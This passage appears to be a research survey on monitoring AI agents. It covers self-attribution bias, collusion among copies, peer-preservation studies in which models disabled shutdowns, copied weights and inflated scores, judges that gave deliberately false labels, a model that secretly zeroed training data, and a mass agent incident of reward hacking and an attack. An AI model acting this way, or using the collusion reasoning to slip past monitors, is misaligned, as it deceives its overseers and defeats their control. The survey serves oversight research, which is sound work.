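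| Handling office email under pressure to leak documents | The monitor | Risk |

For the first task, the researchers chose bugs that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, to get plenty of faulty patches. They used each project's tests to check whether a patch worked. For the second task, they planted requests for unsafe code, such as insecure shell commands, in comments that looked like notes from the project's maintainers. They kept only the patches that contained the requested code, so every patch in that set had a security hole.

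The paper counts ten models but lists eleven, all from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They range from small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

### Faulty work gained the most

This table shows how well the monitor's correctness ratings separated failing patches from working ones, measured by AUROC:

| Where the monitor saw the patch | Its own code | Another model's code |
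|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | not reported |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

In a fresh conversation, the monitor put about 1% of the pairs of one failing and one working patch in the wrong order. When it rated its own patch in the same turn, this rose to about 11%. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which lowered the AUROC, whereas an equal rise would have left it unchanged. The difference may be partly due to the scale, since a working patch that already has a 9 out of 10 can't gain much.

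The last column is less certain than the others. The paper's text gives Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but the caption of the accompanying graph describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Sonnet rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the two columns compare different monitors. The first column doesn't have this problem, because the monitor and the code are the same in all three rows.

A baseline of 0.99 is also surprisingly high, given how many failures GPT-5 missed in its own programs when Pombal and colleagues had it grade them test by test.

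In one setting, self-attribution made approval of the insecure patches five times as likely. Authorship may not be the only cause, because when a model writes and rates a patch in the same reply, the malicious comment is still in the conversation and could affect the rating as it affected the code.

The email task produced some of the largest changes. Claude Opus 4 rated some leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but rated the same leaks 0 when they appeared as its own actions. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Adjusting the alarm threshold can't fix a rating of 0, because a threshold low enough to catch it would flag every action. Khullar and colleagues think deliberate collusion is very unlikely to be the cause, although a reversal like this might look like it.

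Varying Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget on the insecure patches did not consistently change the bias. In some cases the bias was weaker after longer reasoning, perhaps because removing the reasoning afterwards makes the answer less on-policy.

The bias was weaker and less consistent on simpler questions. In one test, ten models rated the harmfulness of prewritten essays. Only three were more lenient on average when the essay appeared to be their own, and Gemma 3 27B was 2.4 points harsher.

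### Why would it matter who took the action?

If a follow-up question simply made monitors generous, they would be generous about anyone's code. To check this, Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches written by themselves and by each other, and compared the fresh-conversation ratings with the previous-turn ones. The gap was largest when the monitor had written the patch, and it often disappeared when another model had. The format alone therefore can't explain the bias. (An appendix describes cross-model tests in which the prompt told the monitor that another model had written the output. If that was also true here, it would be a second reason for the gap to disappear.)

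The monitor must be responding to its own output somehow, but it may not be able to say that the output is its own. In tests by St. Amand and colleagues, models asked whether a single reply in their own turn was theirs did barely better than chance. A better candidate for explaining the leniency is implicit recognition, such as the extra certainty that G. and Lindsey measured after a model's own words. Another model's patch in the same position should produce less certainty. Their experiments didn't include ratings, however, so the link to leniency is a guess.

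Misreading the bug report probably doesn't explain why a model approves its own faulty patch. The same mistake should have affected the fresh-conversation ratings, and those separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly.

The model might also stick to an earlier answer because it can see that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then to give a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also include advice that supposedly came from another model.

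Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. Without any advice, the model never changed a visible answer. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer added no new information about the city.

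Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying the visible answer. They used an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced the model's first answer with the wrong number. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer 8.8% of the time when that was visible. This resembles the difference in how a monitor treats its own code and planted code. But the planted answers were also obviously wrong, so the model could have rejected them without recognizing that they weren't its own.

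### How a good test result can mislead

Developers often test a monitor on a stored collection of actions. This is convenient because dangerous actions are rare in normal use and the same collection can serve for many monitors. But the actions come from people or other models, so the test leaves out actions the monitor took itself, where self-attribution bias is strongest. In the bug-fixing task, a developer who tested only on another model's code would have measured an AUROC of 0.99 for the follow-up question. Asking a follow-up question would have seemed as good as asking in a fresh conversation, and it costs less to run.

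In this invented example, a developer uses a follow-up question to ask the agent to rate the risk of each action, and a rating of 6 or above raises an alarm. The first column shows a test on 100 dangerous actions by other models, and the second shows later results on 100 of the agent's own dangerous actions.

| Risk rating | Dangerous actions in the test | The agent's own dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
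|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| 4–5 | 4 | 20 | 13 |
| 0–3 | 1 | 15 | 85 |
| Alarms at 6 or above | 95 | 65 | 2 |

Based on the test, the monitor should miss 5 dangerous actions in 100, but in use it misses 35. With a threshold of 4 it would miss only 15, but false alarms would rise from 2% of harmless actions to 15%. The developer also has no reason to change the threshold, because the missed actions raise no alarms and the test results look excellent.

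A better test would show the monitor dangerous actions that the agent itself took, in the format the developer plans to use. Khullar and colleagues obtained such actions by planting malicious instructions in code and using email scenarios in which the assistant faced replacement. Developers would need to repeat this for every new model, because an earlier model's actions are not the new model's own.

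### Does it matter if the prompt says "you wrote this"?

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a monitor who wrote a patch changes its rating. In a fresh conversation, they showed the monitor the same insecure patches and said that it had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each monitor's average ratings under these prompts were usually within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. Ratings fell much further when the monitor's own patch appeared in its own turn of the conversation. The researchers conclude that stating the author doesn't reliably cause the bias.

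Chae and colleagues labelled identical work as either the judge's own or another model's, and concluded that the labels alone do bias judges. The results are easier to compare if we express each shift as a share of the scale's range, which is 6 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the models rated | Scale | Effect of stated authorship | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story ingredients | 1–7 | 0.43 | 7% |
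| Research proposals (overall score) | 1–10 | 0.20 | 2% |
| Insecure patches | 0–10 | usually within 0.5 | up to 5% |

The first two rows come from Chae and colleagues and the third from Khullar and colleagues. Their numbers agree more closely than their conclusions, and both sets of data would fit a small effect of stated authorship and a larger effect of implied authorship. The 0.5 is a rough limit on the differences between prompts, so the real effect of stating authorship could be 0.4 or zero. The 0.43 is an average over 4,800 ratings, which is enough to detect an effect that looks negligible next to the shifts from implied authorship.

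Chae and colleagues say they didn't examine less explicit cues, such as signals from the interface. An action's position in a conversation is one such cue, so the two studies mostly complement each other.

The distinction also affects how to interpret Anthropic's test of whether Claude models favour transcripts attributed to Claude. Opus 4.6 showed very little bias. Anthropic generated the transcripts with a small Claude model that wasn't one of the graders, so that graders couldn't affect the result by recognizing their own work.

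That result is reassuring about stated authorship. It doesn't show how leniently Opus 4.6 would rate its own action if asked in a follow-up question, because the test included neither work the grader had produced nor work presented in the grader's own turn.

### Errors that models correct only for other people

Models can also overlook an error in their own turn that they would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors in both positions. For example, a user asks for 1 + 1, and the text "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. One model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when its own reply began with the error, it ended the reply without correcting it.

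Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn / share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

These errors were planted, so the result seems to conflict with the finding that monitors were rarely lenient about planted code. The tasks may explain the difference. Khullar and colleagues asked the monitor for a rating, while Tsui let the model continue after the error without asking it to check anything. When the error is in a user's message, the model is expected to respond to it. Tsui's design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation, so Tsui makes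 no claim about authorship.

The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui collected mistakes that models had left uncorrected and put them in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Some of these corrections could come just from a second try. The models may have been unable to detect many of the remaining errors wherever they appeared, in which case a fresh conversation with the same model wouldn't help.

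Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". Tsui also examined two datasets written by reasoning models, where the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

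Whether an error appears in the model's turn or the user's message also affects the model's internal state. In two small models, Tsui found a direction in the activations that separates errors in the model's turn from the same errors in a user's message. Steering the activations toward the "user" side made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activations along this direction, so it seems to prompt corrections in another way.

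Reasoning training seems to help models correct themselves spontaneously more than it helps them monitor, since Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too. A model can learn to stop partway through a calculation and correct it, but still be too lenient when asked to rate the finished work.

### How much does a fresh conversation help?

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to ask the model to rate the action in a fresh conversation, which takes some extra computation. This worked very well in the bug-fixing experiment, but other studies have found smaller benefits.

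Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and added five errors to each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. A reported problem counted as correct if it matched an added error:

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
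| Original conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh conversation was clearly better than a second review in the original one (p = 0.004), but not clearly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). Song had first reported an advantage over all three alternatives. That advantage shrank after Song averaged the results over several runs and left out one run whose records couldn't be verified.

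This is a weak test of the remedy because the added errors weren't the model's own. If self-attribution bias mainly makes a model more lenient toward its own mistakes, a fresh conversation had little bias to remove. The low recall is still concerning, since the model missed more than 70% of the errors even in the best condition.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies coding models that sometimes cheat by getting around an automatic evaluator instead of solving the problem. In one experiment, a follow-up prompt asked the coder whether its solution was genuine and let it submit a new one. Every coder tested cheated less after this prompt, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate verifier models, which could accept or reject each solution, blocked most of the cheating.

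The coder could revise its work, while the verifier could only let it through or stop it, so the two arrangements differ in more than the conversation. Most verifiers also accepted more cheating when the prompt showed that the solution had passed the automatic evaluator. A fresh conversation removes the implied authorship, but the monitor can still go wrong if it relies on a test that the agent passed by cheating.

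An engineering post from Anthropic describes similar problems with agents that build whole applications. The agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and using a separate agent as the evaluator helped. But this evaluator was still generous toward text and code written by a language model. In early runs it found real problems, reasoned that they weren't important and approved the work anyway. The engineer checked its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. This is one engineer's experience without a controlled comparison, but it suggests that developers should test and adjust even a monitor that runs in a fresh conversation.

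### Long agent runs

Khullar and colleagues studied short tasks, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Agents now work for hours, so a monitor may have to judge an action that depends on hundreds of earlier ones. The bias could grow as the agent's own work fills more of the conversation, or it could weaken as files, web pages and test results separate the action from the request to judge it.

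Compaction saves space in long runs by replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues from there. The original actions disappear from the assistant's turns, which might reduce the bias. But if the agent's summary calls a risky step "routine cleanup", a monitor that sees only the summary may not notice the risk. A context reset, in which a new agent starts from a written handover, could cause the same problem. Neither experiment on fresh conversations tested for it.

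It is also unclear how well the results apply to serious, unprompted misbehaviour. The insecure patches followed planted instructions, and the email leaks came from a scenario designed to pressure the model. The researchers left out computer-use cases in which models refused to accept that they had taken the harmful action or chose a safer one instead.

To test this on long runs, researchers could take complete transcripts from a current agent and have the same model rate selected actions at several points, both in the original conversation and in a new one containing the same evidence. They could then repeat the ratings after the conversation has been compacted into a summary, which would show whether the summary removes the bias or hides how dangerous the actions were.

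## Would a monitor knowingly cover for a copy of itself?

Collusion, unlike leniency, is deliberate. The evidence for it comes from experiments and one large real incident, but none of it is a clear case of a monitor hiding a copy's misconduct.

### What the monitor would need

Suppose a coding agent gives itself a hidden login to a company's server, so that it can keep running after the company tries to shut it down. A monitor built from the same model sees the command and rates it harmless. The usual argument that this could be collusion has four premises:

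1. The monitor has a goal that its overseers would reject, such as keeping copies of itself running.
2. The agent has the same goal, and the hidden login serves it.
3. The monitor believes that the agent is a copy of itself.
4. The monitor expects other copies to cover for the agent too, so that its own silence isn't wasted.

Copies have the same weights, so they would probably share any goal that came from training, but they might not share one that came from the agent's situation. If the agent created the login because of text on a malicious web page, a monitor that never read the page would have no reason to cover for it.

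Self-recognition matters only because it could lead the monitor to believe that the agent is a copy, and the monitor could come to believe that in other ways. The prompt might name the agent's model, or the monitor might assume that it is watching a copy because developers often use one model for both jobs. Hiding the agent's name and style would therefore make collusion harder but wouldn't rule it out. Training that gives a model bad goals might also damage its self-recognition, as Tagade and colleagues found with narrow harmful training.

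A monitor can predict what other copies of itself will do by working out what it would do in their place, without having to recognize any text.

A monitor that knowingly covers for a copy of itself has to avoid getting caught. If developers read its reasoning, it can't write down that it noticed the dangerous action it is letting through. If they mix fake dangerous actions in with the real ones, it exposes itself whenever it lets a fake one through.

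### Twenty checks

Suppose 20 separate copies of the model each check the agent's plan, and each has a 90% chance of choosing not to report it. One report is enough to stop the plan. The chance that no copy reports it is about 12% (0.9²⁰) if the copies decide independently, but 90% if they all make the same decision.

If the copies decide independently, each one has a 0.9 chance of covering for the agent. If they all decide alike, 0.9 is an outsider's estimate of the chance that all of them will cover for it. A developer who tests only one check per plan would measure 90% either way and couldn't tell which was true.

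Real copies probably fall somewhere in between, because they have the same weights but see different prompts and different parts of the plan. If they decide as one with probability c and independently otherwise, the chance that a plan passes n checks is

c × p + (1 − c) × pⁿ

where p is the chance that a copy waives a single check. For 20 checks:

| Chance of waiving one check | Independent (c = 0) | Halfway (c = 0.5) | Alike (c = 1) |
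|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 51% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 35% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 25% | 50% |

With independent copies, each additional check makes the plan much riskier. With copies that decide alike, checks 2 to 20 add nothing.

How an agent expects the copies monitoring it to decide affects whether it attempts a plan at all. If it values success at 1 and getting caught at −4, the plan is worth attempting only when the chance of success is above 80%. The agent would go ahead if it expected its copies to decide as it does, but would give up if it expected independent checks.

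### Can developers prevent collusion?

Eric Drexler has long argued for building AI from many specialized systems instead of one general agent. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his claim that collusion among question-answering systems "can readily be avoided" and discusses what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish AI. He proposes using systems that differ in training, knowledge and role, setting some of them to find fault with others, and restricting how they communicate. A system that receives a question with no context can't easily tell whether the others will back up a lie, or whether the question is a test.

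Drexler claims that some arrangement would work, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. But his claim also does little to defend same-model monitors. He accepts that for some purposes developers should treat several copies as a single source of information. He also suggests precautions for copies, such as keeping them from sharing new information or a clock, and rerunning one from a saved state under changed conditions to see whether its answer changes.

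Critics reply that if very capable systems would all gain by cooperating, it is rash to assume that the designers have anticipated every way they could do so. Copies are the hardest case. Suppose two copies can each earn a reward by reporting the other, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. If their choices are independent, each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But if each is sure that the other will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual silence and mutual reporting, and both prefer silence. If copies reason this way, rewards for reporting may work less well on them than on systems that aren't copies of each other.

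Joe Carlsmith's 2023 work on scheming suggests a motive for covering for a copy. A schemer, in his sense, is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. One reason to behave well is to keep training from changing its goals. This is called goal guarding. A schemer with long-term goals for the world needn't care which copy achieves them. It also has a reason to prevent a copy's exposure, because developers who catch one copy may retrain the model. So it could cover for copies without any sense of kinship. But the motive depends on the goal. A monitor that cares only about its own score in the current conversation would gain by reporting the agent.

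Research on control protocols, which are procedures for getting useful work from models that may be untrustworthy, suggests that precautions can make collusion harder without ruling it out.

### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight models tasks that, if done properly, would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent, the "peer". They never told the models to protect the peer, but all eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes did.

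The tasks were set at a fictional company. In the one closest to monitoring, the model scored 20 of the peer's answers, which were designed to fail, against a benchmark. It knew that the company would retire the peer if the score was too low. In another task, the model graded a set of financial results that deserved a C, and a C would lead to shutdown. In other tasks, the model could edit the file that controlled the shutdown or move the peer's weights to another server. One task compared the model's scoring when it believed people were watching with its scoring when it didn't.

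Each model learned about its peer from a record of their past work together, which included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected trusted peers most, but they also protected some they described as uncooperative. The models didn't need to recognize a peer's writing, because the record described the relationship.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates of models protecting their peers. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Neither figure measures score inflation, the behaviour most like a monitor's false report, but Gemini 3 Pro's private notes show that it knowingly inflated scores. It invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers correct and noted that this would lift the peer above the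 threshold.

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Such a refusal is a problem for a company that needs the work done, but the overseers at least know that no check has taken place.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the main experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and peer. The effect mostly went in the same direction, but its size sometimes changed. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues had also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% rate is therefore not a stable property of Gemini 3 Flash.

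The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is the best evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, although it can't exclude a modest one. With 50 runs on each side and rates near 50%, a difference of almost 20 points could go undetected. Monitoring could still fail without such loyalty, because a model that dislikes getting anyone into trouble could cover for an agent whether or not the agent is a copy.

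Protective behaviour didn't simply increase with ability. In a family of Qwen models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the smaller ones generally showed more of it. More reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2. Kimi K2.5 wasn't confused about its instructions. In 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, it noted the conflict with its task in its reasoning and gave a justification.

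Yang tested four models in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) and found that a peer's presence also changed how they handled their own shutdown. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of trials without a peer and 43% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2% and 83%. Some models overrode the shutdown strategically, some refused on principle, and some complied fully.

These scenarios differ from real monitoring, where a model reading a log of commands rarely learns that a low score will get another model shut down, one it trusts at 9.5 out of 10. According to Kahn, researchers at Google DeepMind found that models in earlier shutdown experiments had schemed to save themselves largely because their prompts stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, answers that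 her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the weight-copying tasks in two coding tools that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights frequently. Those tests address the objection that the software was unrealistic, but they still used an invented story.

Potter and colleagues don't know the cause. The models might be playing a role, imitating stories in their training data, applying their training against harm too broadly, or pursuing a real goal of preserving other models. A model that was only playing a role might behave differently when it has to check thousands of routine commands.

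### Judges that gave false labels on purpose

The strongest evidence that a model will knowingly give a false verdict to protect another model's behaviour comes from Anthropic's research on its own and other companies' models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) showed judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction to help with mass surveillance or with experiments designed to distress AI systems. The judges had to say only whether the model had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

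The prompt added that the developer would use transcripts with this label as negative examples, to discourage the same behaviour in future models. An honest label would therefore help to train the refusals away. This table shows how often each judge gave the wrong label in 90 attempts:

| Judge | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% |
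| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% |

In one example, Mythos Preview reasoned that the literal answer was "non-compliant", considered what that label would do to future models, and answered "compliant".

Lynch and colleagues then reversed the stated consequence, so that the "compliant" transcripts would become the negative examples. Wrong labels fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. The transcripts and the correct answer had not changed, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the earlier wrong labels.

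A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude judges' wrong labels to between 6.7% and 23.3%, and several judges now often declined to give a label. Another version kept the original definition but offered "decline to label" as an official answer. The judges mostly chose that option, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false label 26.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 16.7%. Because the judges had an honest option in this version, the lack of one can't explain these false labels.

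Using more copies of the judge might not help. In the 20-check example, one honest copy is enough to stop the plan, but developers often combine judges by majority vote. If five copies of Opus 4.8 each independently gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time, the majority would be wrong 89% of the time.

The judges' agreement with the refusals explains the results better than loyalty to a copy. Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge in the table that was the same model as the one refusing, and its error rate was about the same as those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, so being an exact copy apparently made little difference. However, some of Opus 4.8's reasoning did object to "training future versions of me". The judges weren't hiding anything dangerous, and many people would approve of the refusals. But they gave false labels to overseers who had asked for accurate ones, and a judge could also mislabel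 a harmful action that it considered justified.

The gap between Claude and the other models is harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, and didn't search as hard for issues that might move GPT or Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most honest judge in the table, was the worst offender in another of their scenarios. In that one, a fictional lab planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini objected, lost the argument, and in 11 of 20 runs secretly interfered, for example by replacing the data for the procedure with zeros so that the training run would only appear to work. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one run, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. (Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so it may have been responding partly to that.)

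Whether a model shields another therefore seems to depend on what is at stake. Lynch and colleagues point out that a research agent could sabotage a training run and a judge with the same objection could decide not to report it. They observed each failure separately but not both together.

### Agents that helped each other without being asked

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, some discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and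 data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most were copies of each other.

Some of the agents' behaviour looks like solidarity. Agents shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some handed over their notes when they were about to run out of budget. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might show the rest how the scoring worked. Agents also used their peers' behaviour as an excuse. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so.

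Self-interest explains much of the rest. METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and only 21 as mentioning helping peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check the labels closely. The agents all believed they faced the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one would work for many. The volunteers also often sacrificed little, because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer to their task.

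The agents' solidarity also had limits. Some volunteers hesitated until other agents pressed them. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner through a hacked account, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. Agents ignored agreements, overwrote each other's work and complained about it. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, so they may have been applying a habit useful elsewhere.

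The agents knew each other by the names they posted under and the tasks they were working on. This caused trouble when one accidentally posted under another's name. Another agent worried that messages might be malicious fakes, and at least 19 agents began publishing keys so others could verify their messages. An agent that recognized its own style in a message might have learned that it came from the same model, but not which copy had sent it or what that copy intended.

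The incident shows that copies can cooperate in serious misconduct on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about monitors, because nobody had asked these agents to watch each other. The few that considered alerting someone mostly decided that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. A monitor has both the job and the means, so the same model might well report an agent if it were the monitor.

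### How to tell leniency from collusion

METR faced this problem in its own investigation. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 of them, including some of Sol's own. They noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with a harmless-looking description, to private Hugging Face code. Sol's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol analyst to review it, the second analyst suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, since the message board had approved the change.

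METR found no specific evidence that either analyst meant to mislead, but couldn't rule it out. It might help to compare how charitably Sol judged each model's transcripts in the largest set, which has 122 by Sol and 1,074 by the unreleased model. Sol should be more charitable to its own transcripts if it was protecting copies of itself, and about equally charitable to both if it tends to adopt the viewpoint of whatever it reads. People would have to grade a sample of each for reference, because one model may have behaved worse than the other.

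A sharper test is to change what happens after an honest report, as Lynch and colleagues did. A lenient monitor misjudges the action, so its rating shouldn't depend on whether the agent faces a shutdown. A colluding monitor has judged the action correctly and has a reason to lie only if the truth would hurt the agent. But a monitor might also lie to protect a stranger or a human employee, so the experiment has to vary the agent's identity too. Here are invented risk ratings, out of 10, for the hidden login:

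| Monitor | Copy, faces shutdown | Copy, no consequence | Other model, faces shutdown | Other model, no consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient toward its own work | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Covers for copies | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Covers for any agent | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Doesn't see the danger | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The differences would be smaller in practice, and a monitor that suspected a test could give honest ratings in all four conditions. Its written reasoning might then help. If a monitor writes that the login is dangerous and then rates it 2, that is strong evidence that it knowingly gave a false rating. Reasoning that doesn't mention the danger is much weaker evidence that the rating was honest, because models don't always write down what determined their answer.

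Researchers can also vary who the monitor believes acted. A colluding monitor should respond to being told that the agent is a copy, wherever the action appears. Khullar and colleagues found that telling monitors they had written a patch mattered much less than placing the patch in their own turn. Leniency would produce this result, which is hard to explain as a monitor deliberately covering for itself.

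## Would a monitor from a different model be safer?

A monitor built from the same model as the agent may have the same gaps in its knowledge and so miss the agent's mistakes. Running the monitor in a fresh conversation doesn't fill those gaps. A different model might have the missing knowledge and catch those mistakes, but this depends on how often different models make the same ones.

### What a second check is worth

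Suppose an agent looks over each plan before acting, a monitor then checks the plan again, and each of them misses 10% of the dangerous plans. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of the dangerous plans get past both. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses, the chance that both miss a plan is

p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

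| Correlation | Both miss the plan | Share of the agent's misses that the monitor also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

A developer who tests the monitor on a random sample of dangerous plans will measure a 10% miss rate in every row. But the monitor is only needed for plans that the agent failed to stop, and at a correlation of 0.5 the monitor misses more than half of those.

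A less accurate monitor can therefore be the better choice. A monitor that misses 20% of dangerous plans lets fewer than 5.5% past both checks if its correlation with the agent is below 0.29. For a monitor that misses 30%, the correlation has to be below 0.18, and one that misses half would have to be almost completely independent of the agent.

These calculations apply to honest mistakes. An agent that misbehaves deliberately can pick a plan it expects the monitor to miss, and it can probably predict a copy of itself better than it can predict an unfamiliar model.

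### How often do different models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

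Sharing a developer raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger one. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more, by about 13.5 points on the smaller leaderboard and 5 points on the larger one. So two strong models from different companies can share more errors than two average models from the same company.

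Some of this agreement may be harmless. If a leaderboard's answer key is wrong on some questions, accurate models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. But wrong answer keys don't explain as easily why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A developer who buys a monitor from another company therefore can't be sure that it is very different from their own model.

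To compare models of different accuracy, researchers need to allow for the fact that two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With a₁ and a₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the right option, and k options per question,

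chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

For example, suppose two models give the same answer to 75% of a set of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 65% and their similarity is 0.28. If each is right half the time, chance agreement is 33% and their similarity is 0.63, because they must be making many of the same mistakes.

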